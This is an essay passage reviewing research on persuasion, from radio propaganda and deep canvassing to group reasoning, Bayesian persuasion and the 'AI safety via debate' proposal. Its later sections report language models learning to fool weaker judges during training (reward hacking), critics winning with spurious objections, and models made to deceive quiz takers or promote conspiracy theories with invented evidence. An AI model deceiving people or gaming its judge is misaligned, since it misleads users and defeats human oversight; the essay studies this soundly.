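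The estimate is also rough, with a margin of error running from about 11% to 46%. The listening figures come from a 1938 poll that asked people to remember what they had listened to before the election. Coughlin may have been exceptionally persuasive, or about as persuasive as an effective news channel.

In the late 1930s Coughlin became more openly anti-Semitic. His newspaper serialised *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged record of a supposed Jewish plot to rule the world. Cities with better reception of his broadcasts then became more likely to form a chapter of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. They had not been more likely to form one earlier, when he attacked Jews less, which suggests that people were responding to what he said and not just to a good signal.

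### German radio under two governments

Coughlin kept his audience when he changed his message. The message on German radio changed more abruptly, because the Nazis took control of it. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with and without access to radio. While the democratic government controlled the political news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the broadcasts favoured the Nazis, and access to radio helped them instead. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues found that a month of Nazi control fully undid the earlier effect.

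This is the closest the field evidence comes to testing whether a medium favours one side. The radio sets and most of the listeners stayed the same, and votes moved towards whoever controlled the broadcasts. Nazi propaganda needed only a month, but some of the reversal may have come from the effect of anti-Nazi news wearing off once listeners stopped hearing it, so the speed doesn't by itself show that the propaganda was more persuasive.

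Hitler's speeches seem to have won few votes. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) compared how the Nazi vote changed in places where he spoke and in similar places where he didn't, across five national elections. The speeches made almost no difference except in the 1932 presidential runoff, which followed an unusually short, intense and one-sided campaign. This evidence is weaker than the radio evidence in one respect, because the party chose where Hitler spoke, whereas radio reception depended partly on hills. Still, the party presumably chose places where it thought a speech would help, which makes the small effect more striking. One plausible reason for it is that most people who came to hear him already supported him.

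### Deep canvassing

The best field evidence of persuasion for good comes from deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks a voter on her doorstep about her views, listens without judging them, and exchanges personal stories with her about the subject. A canvasser discussing transgender people might ask the voter about a time when others treated her badly for being different.

Research on the method began with a 2014 study in *Science* in which short conversations with gay canvassers appeared to change people's minds about same-sex marriage for months. The journal retracted the study the next year, after David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students, tried to build on it and found irregularities in the data.

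They then ran their own experiment, *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), in which they randomly assigned 501 Miami-area voters to talk with a canvasser either about transgender people, for about ten minutes, or about recycling. The first group became less prejudiced, and the difference was still there three months later. It was larger than the average fall in Americans' prejudice against gay people between 1998 and 2012. These voters were also more supportive of an anti-discrimination law, even after seeing opposing arguments. Canvassers who were not transgender were as effective as those who were.

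Kalla and Broockman's *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters. One experiment compared canvassers who only gave arguments for including unauthorised immigrants with canvassers who gave the same arguments and also exchanged stories with voters without judging them. The arguments alone had no effect. The conversations with stories reduced hostility by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The lasting effect is consistent with the laboratory finding that people remember stories for longer than statistics.

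The canvassers mostly avoided the tricks that critics of rhetoric complain about, since they talked with one voter at a time and let her answer. But the part of the conversation that worked gave her the least general evidence about immigration, and it doesn't obviously require a good cause. A canvasser who wanted immigrants deported could also listen kindly, ask about a time when the voter had felt unsafe, and tell a true story about a crime. Broockman and Kalla tested the method in only one direction, so their experiments can't show whether it would work equally well in the other.

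### Comparing the harm with the good

| Campaign | Why some people were exposed and others not | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| RTLM, 1994 | Hills blocked the signal | 12–13% more people prosecuted where coverage was one standard deviation higher |
| Coughlin, 1936 | Terrain weakened the signal | Roosevelt's vote share 2.4 points lower where the signal was one standard deviation stronger |
| Hitler's speeches, up to 1933 | The party chose where he spoke | Almost none, except in one runoff |
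| Deep canvassing on immigration, 2020 | Random assignment | Hostility 0.08 standard deviations lower |

None of these effects is overwhelming, but murders, votes and attitudes can't be measured on a common scale, so the table can't show whether harm was easier to achieve than good. A small change in behaviour can also matter more in one setting than another. In Rwanda the state was already organising a massacre, and people moved by the radio recruited others. A voter who feels slightly warmer towards immigrants may never have a chance to act on that feeling. Broadcasting also reaches far more people than canvassing. Each canvasser in the 2020 experiments spoke to about 30 people, while RTLM could reach roughly a fifth of Rwandans, day after day.

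The choice of cases also makes the comparison harder. Economists studied RTLM because a genocide took place, and they have less reason to look for hateful stations that everybody ignored. Broadcasting has sometimes served better causes too. Danning lists a study of Italy in the Second World War, which found that resistance activity varied with BBC reception, which was affected by sunspots. Another study on his list found no link between access to West German television and protests in East Germany. A few notorious or promising campaigns can't show how often persuasion succeeds for good causes and for bad ones.

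These studies also don't yield a likelihood ratio for true and false claims, because they record what people did or how they felt, and seldom what they believed. RTLM's broadcasters falsely told listeners that Tutsi civilians as a whole were conspiring with the rebels. They also made it clear that the authorities wouldn't punish anyone for killing Tutsis, and that Hutus who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. This second message was largely true, and militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A man who joined the killing because he believed he could loot his neighbours' houses without punishment was acting monstrously on an accurate belief. Yanagizawa-Drott's figures don't distinguish him from a man who killed because he believed in the conspiracy.

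The outcomes in the other studies are just as hard to classify. A vote against Roosevelt isn't a false belief, and a voter could have had sound reasons for it. Warmer feelings towards immigrants may fit the facts better than hostility, but a rating on a scale doesn't show whether a voter has learnt anything about immigrants.

### Control of the channel and the beliefs of the audience

Propaganda seems to have worked best where nobody was answering it. Hitler's speeches helped him only in his most one-sided campaign, and the Nazis gained from radio once they had taken their opponents off the air. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans. In the first days of the crisis, Radio Rwanda played classical music while RTLM reported what was happening.

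The audience's existing beliefs also mattered. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio increased anti-Semitic acts most in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and reduced them where there had historically been little. Coughlin, a priest, had more influence where more voters were Catholic. Straus found that perpetrators who listened to RTLM were more likely to hold racist views of Tutsis, though he could not tell whether the station had given them those views or attracted people who already held them. If propaganda mainly strengthens what people already think, it will do the most damage where false and hateful ideas are common, and a decent campaign should do best among people who half agree with it.

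Schooling also made a difference. RTLM's effect on violence was about half as strong where primary education was one standard deviation higher, which meant only six more heads of Hutu households in every hundred with some schooling. This was despite Rwandan schools teaching a version of history full of ethnic stereotypes, which might have made people easier to persuade. Wang likewise found that Coughlin had less influence in counties where more people could read. Yanagizawa-Drott's explanation is that people who could read had access to newspapers, including at least 30 that did not support the government. If so, being able to read about the same events elsewhere was enough to weaken the radio's influence, even if school did not make people better judges of what they heard.

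## When does argument favour the truth, and does opposition help?

Radio propaganda had less effect where more people could read, perhaps because newspapers gave them a second account of the same events. People who argue in person can also ask for a reason, object to it and hear the reply. Alexander called argument an asymmetric weapon because logic done properly proves only true things. Psychologists have tested how close ordinary argument comes to that standard by giving groups problems with known answers and recording which answers the groups accepted.

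### One person with the right answer

Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Few people see this for themselves, and most answer that nobody can tell, because they aren't told whether Linda is married. But anyone who does see it can explain it in two sentences, and a listener can check both.

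Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave the puzzle to students in Switzerland, first alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63% after discussion. The 11 groups with at least one member who had solved it alone all adopted the right answer. In five of these groups, a single student won over others who had all agreed on the wrong answer. In four, the most confident member had been wrong. Many students also learnt how to solve such puzzles, as 39% then solved two new ones alone.

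The researchers wanted to separate arguments from the people making them, so they gave 42 students in Paris three trick problems and then a printed argument by an earlier participant. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the tempting answer is 10. Students with a wrong answer changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases after reading an argument for the right one, but students with the right answer never changed theirs in the 35 cases where they read an argument for a wrong one.

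That comparison makes argument look better than it is, because someone who has solved a problem already knows what is wrong with the tempting answer. In a later, fairer control experiment, the researchers changed the puzzle to ask whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, so that "cannot be determined" became correct, but they kept the same argument for "yes". With the original puzzle, 21 of 50 people who had got it wrong switched to "yes". With the altered one, only 1 of 26 people who had answered "cannot be determined" switched. The argument had a likelihood ratio of about 11, though the lower rate rests on one person. The impression that a speaker is honest has a ratio of about 1.15.

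The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis proposed in 1986 that a right answer is demonstrable to a group under four conditions. The members must agree on the system of ideas the problem belongs to, such as arithmetic. They must have enough information between them to solve it. Those who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right solution. Whoever is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

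The first condition failed in one of the Swiss groups. The group included a student who had solved the puzzle, but it decided that a widower is neither married nor unmarried, so "yes" didn't follow. Its members understood the logic but rejected the puzzle's terms. Trouche and colleagues left this group out of their count.

The last condition can fail because the person who is right says nothing. Aramovich and Larson, whose work Trouche and colleagues review, found that people who alone had the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves when they weren't confident. Trouche and colleagues also review a study in which Zarnoth and Sniezek gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, the pair adopted her answer in all 24 cases. When she was wrong, they still adopted it in 7 of 12 cases, so a pair can choose a confident answer over a correct one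 even when the problem is easy. Trouche and colleagues suspect that some people in such studies had guessed correctly from a list of options and so had no argument to offer.

### When the others cannot check the answer

Discussion also helps crowds find correct answers. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) tested 1,958 visitors to science fairs in 11 French towns, in groups of 20 to 208. People thought alone for five minutes, then talked to their neighbours for ten. Correct answers rose from 12% to 84% on the puzzle about Linda and from 41% to 91% on a version of the bat-and-ball problem.

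Other groups estimated how many goals were scored in the 2010 World Cup (145) or how many lifts the Empire State Building has (73). Group members couldn't prove their answers from what they knew, but discussion still helped. The average person's error fell from 96 to 52 for the goals and from 55 to 48 for the lifts. For the goals, however, the average of a group's guesses came no closer to the truth, because guesses that were far too high and guesses that were too low had already cancelled out before the discussion. Mercier and Claidière found no problem on which discussion did harm.

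*Group Problem Solving*, a set of University of Oregon course notes, gives the usual rule as "truth-supported wins", meaning that a group accepts a right answer if at least two members have reached it. One member is enough when the answer becomes obvious once somebody explains it. On a question of vocabulary or general knowledge, the second member may have no new argument and can only vouch for the first member's answer. This still helps members who can't check the answer themselves, because they can count how many people support it.

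An argument that the hearer cannot check therefore works much like testimony. Even if it is sound, he has to judge it by how sure the speaker seems, how well she talks and who agrees with her. These are weaker evidence of the truth than the argument itself would be if he could follow it.

Discussion can even make a group less accurate. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) asked 250 students to judge whether statements about American politics and history were true. One example was the claim that the national debt had more than doubled under Ronald Reagan. The students voted in groups of five and earned a dollar whenever the majority was right. Some groups could exchange messages for up to three minutes before voting. The researchers classed a statement as easy if more than 60% of people had leaned towards the correct answer beforehand, and as hard if fewer than 40% had.

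| Statements | Individual votes correct, no chat | Group decisions correct, no chat | Individual votes correct, chat | Group decisions correct, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

In the first row, chat made individuals more accurate but groups less accurate, because members who had talked tended to be wrong together. If five people each have a 77% chance of being right and vote independently, the majority will be right 92% of the time, which is what happened without chat. At 81% each, an independent majority would be right 95% of the time, but after a chat the majority was right only 83% of the time. Independence did not help on hard statements, because when each person is usually wrong, an independent majority is wrong more often than any one member.

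Groups also do badly when each member holds only part of the evidence. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. All three know the same two good things about the weaker candidate, and each knows a different good thing about the stronger one. Each person counts two points to one for the weaker candidate, though together they could count three to two for the stronger. Rothmund and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability*, studied such choices, which psychologists call hidden profiles. People in the majority were more inclined to favour information that supported their existing preference than people in the minority were, and they were less likely to find the right option. Making the task more demonstrable reduced this bias only when people had not been told what the others preferred.

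### A prosecutor who tells no lies

The people in these experiments had no reason to want a wrong answer to win, but a lawyer or a salesman often does. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how much such a speaker can influence a perfectly rational listener without lying.

In their main example, a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty, so without further evidence she acquits everybody. The prosecutor can order any test, but he must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the test works.

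A perfect test would get him 30 convictions. He does better with a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and also flags 3 in 7 of the innocent ones, which is another 30 people. Of the 60 defendants it flags, half are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, because it appears for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 innocent ones:

3/7 (prior odds) × 7/3 = 1 (posterior odds)

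The judge convicts a defendant who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent, so at least half of those convicted must be guilty. Only 30 defendants are guilty, so the prosecutor can get at most 60 convictions.

The test tracks the truth, since it flags the guilty more than twice as often as the innocent, and the judge interprets every result correctly. Yet she makes as many mistakes as she would without it, because she convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones. Only the prosecutor benefits, because he designed the evidence to be just strong enough to change her decision.

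The judge could protect herself by convicting only when guilt was at least 90% likely. The prosecutor could then flag at most one innocent person for every nine guilty ones, so he would get about 33 convictions, about three of them wrong. She would be no better at evaluating evidence than before, but he would have to supply better evidence to get a conviction.

The example depends on the prosecutor committing himself before he knows the test's result. If he could run ten tests and report only the one he liked, the judge would have to allow for the other nine. But people who argue for a living often choose what to find out. A drug company chooses which rival drug to compare its own with, and a lawyer chooses which questions to ask an expert.

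### What a rival can add

Suppose the defence can order a second test for the 60 defendants whom the first one flagged. It chooses a test that identifies one guilty person and is inconclusive for the other 59. Of those 59, 29 are guilty, which is just under half, so the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor gets one conviction instead of 60. The defence hasn't lied either, and the judge still makes 29 mistakes.

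The prosecutor can avoid this by ordering a perfect test. Once the judge knows who is guilty, no further test can change her mind, so he keeps his 30 convictions. Opposition helps here because each side has to prepare for what the other could do next. If the prosecutor didn't expect a second test, the defence would merely replace one slanted result with another.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined a related problem in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Their speakers know the facts and can prove them, but may keep quiet. For example, a used-car dealer might have an inspector's report that scores a car from 1 to 10. If the dealer won't show it, a suspicious buyer assumes the worst. A dealer with a 10 will therefore show his report. A dealer with a 9 would otherwise be mistaken for someone with a worse car, so he shows his too, and so on down the scale until only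 dealers with a 1 have nothing to gain from showing theirs. The buyer learns every score even though the dealer has no rival.

But she has to be sophisticated enough to know that the report exists, know what the dealer wants, and treat his silence as bad news. A trusting buyer who assumes that a car without a report is average will overpay for the worst cars. Competition can make up for her lack of suspicion. If a second dealer has seen the report and wants her to buy elsewhere, he will show it to her when the score is bad. The first dealer will show it when the score is good, so she only has to believe the report she is shown.

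This works only if somebody gains by revealing each important fact. Two companies whose painkillers both damage the stomach may compete fiercely on price and speed of relief, but neither will mention the damage. The person who would gain must also know the fact and be able to prove it, and the hearer must understand the proof. If the first dealer says the car is sound and the second can only assert that it's a wreck, the buyer has two claims from people with opposite motives and is hardly better off than before.

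### The proposal to have AI systems debate

People who supervise AI systems may face the buyer's problem, because a system may know much more than they do. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two copies of a system argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, each rewarded for winning. They hoped that the honest side would win because it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend everything her story implies, so her opponent can attack its weakest point.

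In an example from "AI safety via debate", one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can check how long a passport takes, even though she couldn't compare every possible holiday.

The researchers also offered an argument from the mathematics of computation. A judge with limited time can check a single expert's answer only if it has a reasonably short proof. If she watched two perfect debaters, she could in principle settle a much larger class of questions, including some whose proofs would be far too long to read, because she only has to check the step on which the debate ends. The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge gets that last step right. A real debater might build an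 argument so tangled that her opponent can't find the mistake in it, even knowing there is one.

Their first experiment used images of handwritten digits. A program acting as judge saw only six pixels of each image, chosen in turn by two debaters who could see the whole image. The judge identified 89% of the digits, compared with 59% without the debate. The debaters couldn't forge pixels, so the game met one of the main requirements that Milgrom and Roberts had identified.

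Experiments with language models suggest that debate can help judges find the truth. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Debaters could quote the text, and a program checked that the quotations were real. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without debaters. Language models acting as judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48%. Judges were also more accurate when the researchers selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness.

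Another 2024 study, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, added problems in mathematics, programming and logic, where judges could see everything the debaters could. Judges did better with a debate than with a lone adviser arguing for an assigned answer. But they clearly outperformed judges who answered without help only when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. On the other problems the results were mixed. Much of the benefit of debate in these early studies may therefore have come from giving judges evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning.

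### Human judges and AI judges

An argument can also be good without being persuasive. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro and colleagues report that language models were more persuasive when they defended positions they had endorsed beforehand. Yet in side-by-side comparisons, their arguments *against* those positions were rated higher for quality, especially clarity and relevance. When debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage, which is unrelated to who is right. The study used questions of opinion, so it can't show whether true claims won more often.

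*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same team, used questions of fact. The team recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technical subjects. One question was whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued the two sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

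Before the debate, 41.3% of the judges chose the right answer, and afterwards 57.6% did. Other judges heard only a lone adviser, who argued for the right answer about half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, although they became more confident. Hearing an opponent therefore seems to have helped judges without making them reliable. The debate judges began below the 50% that guessing would produce, so part of their gain could come from giving up a false belief without finding a true one. Another group scored 58.4% on a question related to the one debated, which was not clearly better than chance.

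Small groups of human judges were also right 63% of the time after the debate and 62% after discussing it together, so discussion did not improve their accuracy. The highest accuracy, 65%, came from combining the judges' separate votes and giving more weight to the more confident ones. This fits Burdea and Woon's finding that groups can do worse when members stop judging independently.

Language models made less consistent judges. The table gives the accuracy of six of them before and after they read the debates.

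| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the improvement in GPT-5.2 and the decline in Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, could answer most of these questions correctly before the debates, but it then abandoned so many right answers that its accuracy was no better than chance. The better models had little room to improve, since their training data probably included the relevant facts.

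Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and instructed some to hold a true general belief about the subject and others a false one. Debate moved both groups further in the direction they already leaned. Accuracy rose from 91% to 97% among judges with the true belief and fell from 11% to 4% among those with the false one. When the judges then discussed the case, they tended to give in to the majority. A lone dissenter gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong answer 18% of the time.

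That is nearly the reverse of the result in the Swiss groups, where a lone student with the right answer won the argument every time. The evidence that falsehood was more persuasive is only tentative, because the gap between correct and mistaken dissenters could no longer be distinguished from chance once the researchers allowed for how confident everyone was. When panels mixed different models and personas, mistaken dissenters gave in more often than correct ones, by 26% to 19%. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so discussion among them may bring in few new reasons.

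### Critics that judges check and critics that judges believe

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In the experiments, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and another copy of the same model, acting as critic, decided whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

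The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's score. The 100-point scale gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well just by approving everything.

| Problems | Debaters (share they solve alone) | Judge (share it solves alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 points |
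| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | None |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 points (within chance) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 points |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. A bigger gap in problem-solving ability between debaters and judge did not reliably mean a bigger gain, as the first two rows show. Where debate helped, the judge also treated the critic's objections as claims to check. If the critic said a program would fail on a certain input, for example, the judge could work through that input. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and only noted that it disagreed.

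The AI judges that gained nothing had treated an argument as testimony. A critic's disagreement is weak evidence if the critic is no better a judge than the hearer, and listening made these judges worse off because they stopped checking for themselves. With only five pairings, the study can't show whether checking caused the difference in results or whether more capable models are better at everything, including checking. The weak critics and credulous judges also occurred together, so we don't know what would happen if a credulous judge heard a good critic.

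Where debate helped, the main effect was that judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. One objection from the critic was enough to produce this effect, and further rounds of reply made no measurable difference.

### Training a system to win

Those models were not specifically trained to win arguments. Under Irving's proposal, developers would reward debaters for winning, which could teach them to use whatever persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this with mathematics problems. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve the problems, and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

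Without an opponent, the solver learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers. The judge approved more and more of its solutions while the share that were correct fell. The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic too, rewarding it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. With the critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as it had been at the start. The solver's best accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6% without a critic to 74.7% with one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the real answers. It mattered more that the solver's accuracy stayed high as training continued, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop.

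Competition worked only after the researchers limited the length of objections. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections until it won almost every case. Close to two-thirds of the solver's answers were correct at the start of training, so the critic was presumably defeating many right answers. An objection that succeeds equally often against right and wrong answers has a likelihood ratio of 1, even if it sounds expert. Limiting critics to between 50 and 150 words solved the problem but left them less room to explain real mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that without a limit like this, training debaters to win will probably teach them to fool the judge.

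A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also in 2026, went less well. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The two teams used different models and problems. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could solve most of the easier problems before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting how much it could reason before answering.

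Letting the solver answer the critic also helped. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the solver learned to fool it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from replies, but their critics could agree with a correct solution and had not been trained to win. Replies may matter more when the critic has learned to object to everything.

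## When an AI system does the persuading, does the truth have an advantage?

A chatbot talking to a user usually has no opponent who gains by pointing out its mistakes, as it would in a debate. The user has to notice any mistakes herself, and whoever runs the system can choose which conclusion it argues for. To test whether truth helps in such conversations, researchers have had language models argue for true conclusions in some and false conclusions in others, and measured how much people's views changed.

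### Reasons to expect an advantage and reasons to doubt it

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reviews the early research on persuasion by language models. It considers three things that might happen once well-written arguments exist for every position. People might change their minds more often and for worse reasons. They might become so wary of clever arguments that they stop listening to good ones. Or true and valid arguments might beat specious ones, so that people come to agree on more. The paper supports this last hope by citing an experiment on AI debate, in which an opponent was present.

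Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, give reasons on both sides that resemble Aristotle's and Harford's. Strong arguments move people more than weak ones, and a model arguing for the truth should have better material. But listeners respond to whatever looks like evidence, and a model free to invent things can supply whatever looks best.

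A single language model can argue for both true and false claims, so the two sides have almost equally skilled speakers, although training may have made the model better at defending true claims. It also has no reputation to lose, and Jones and Bergen point out that a model can keep defending a weak or immoral position under social pressure that would make a person give up.

### A quiz with money on both sides

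Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for right answers. Most chatted with a persuader during the quiz. For half of these quiz takers, the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and for the other half it was a person, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful. Another 180 people took the quiz alone.

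| Persuader | Agreed when it argued for the right answer | Agreed when it argued for the wrong answer | Accuracy with a truthful persuader | Accuracy with a deceptive persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time.

Quiz takers agreed with Claude about 1.9 times as often when it was right as when it was wrong. That ratio alone doesn't show that truth has an advantage, because people working alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8%, a ratio of about 2.4. Many of those who agreed with a truthful persuader would have given the same answer without one.

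Compared with the solo quiz, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders raised it by 7.8 points and lowered it by 7.8. Counted in points, truth had no advantage with either kind of persuader. (Agreeing with a truthful persuader means answering correctly, so Claude's 88.6% and 82.4% ought to be the same number. The main text doesn't explain why they differ, and the human figures differ in the same way.)

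Comparing the effects in points may understate how well truthful persuasion worked, however. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the high score in the solo quiz left truthful persuaders less room to improve accuracy than deceivers had to reduce it. If we assume that nobody moved away from the answer the persuader argued for, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right. By that measure, truthful persuasion was nearly twice as effective as deception. But people who would have been wrong were probably less sure of their answers, so they may have been easier to persuade whether or not the persuader was truthful.

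Claude's lead over the human persuaders is more worrying, because it was larger when both were deceiving. Quiz takers paired with Claude were 4.4 points more accurate than those paired with a human when both persuaders argued for right answers, and 7.3 points less accurate when both deceived. GPT-5's lead over human advisors in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also came mostly from false claims. In a follow-up by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 won more agreement than the first study's human persuaders only when it was deceiving.

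Quiz takers became harder for Claude to deceive as the quiz went on. Its lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because people resisted more when it argued for wrong answers. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Agreement with human persuaders didn't fall in the same way. But people can only notice Claude's deception this way if they know the answer to at least one of the questions.

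### Talking people into conspiracy theories and out of them

Across four studies, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. Each person then exchanged messages with a language model, typically for five to ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. In all but the third study, they allowed it to make up evidence. A separate fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

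The first study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and the difference in size between these effects was well within chance. The second study used ordinary GPT-4o and found similar results. The safeguards made almost no difference, because the ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

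| Model | Change in belief, arguing for the theory | Change in belief, arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

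Truth had one advantage that these averages do not show, which is that very large changes of mind were more common in its direction. In the first study, 16% of the people whom the model argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those whom it argued into one. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because participants started at 55 on average and so had more room to fall than to rise. The fourth study, which used newer models, found the same pattern.

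The overall lack of an advantage fits Jones and colleagues' finding that truth hardly helped an AI advisor when the hearer had been undecided. Costello and colleagues chose only undecided people, to compare movement in both directions fairly. Their result may not hold for convinced sceptics, who might better resist a conspiracy theory, or for convinced believers, who might better resist the truth.

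People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. This kind of trust is a response bias and doesn't help people tell true claims from false ones. People who used AI often were somewhat harder to persuade.

### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief in a theory by about two-thirds less, but lowered belief by about as much as before, 11 points. Arguing for the truth had no average advantage without this instruction, but with it moved people more than twice as far as arguing against the truth.

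Some of the drop came from conversations in which the model changed sides. When it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not try to in about 15% of conversations, and in many of these it started by giving accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was about 64% as effective as ordinary GPT-4o. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the conversations in which the model changed sides, but by these figures its weaker arguments account for slightly more of it.

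Developers can also build such a restriction into a model. The fourth study tested four leading models from early 2026 with their makers' default safeguards and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 changed belief substantially in both directions. When instructed to promote the theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to do so in only 21% of conversations. More often it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false.

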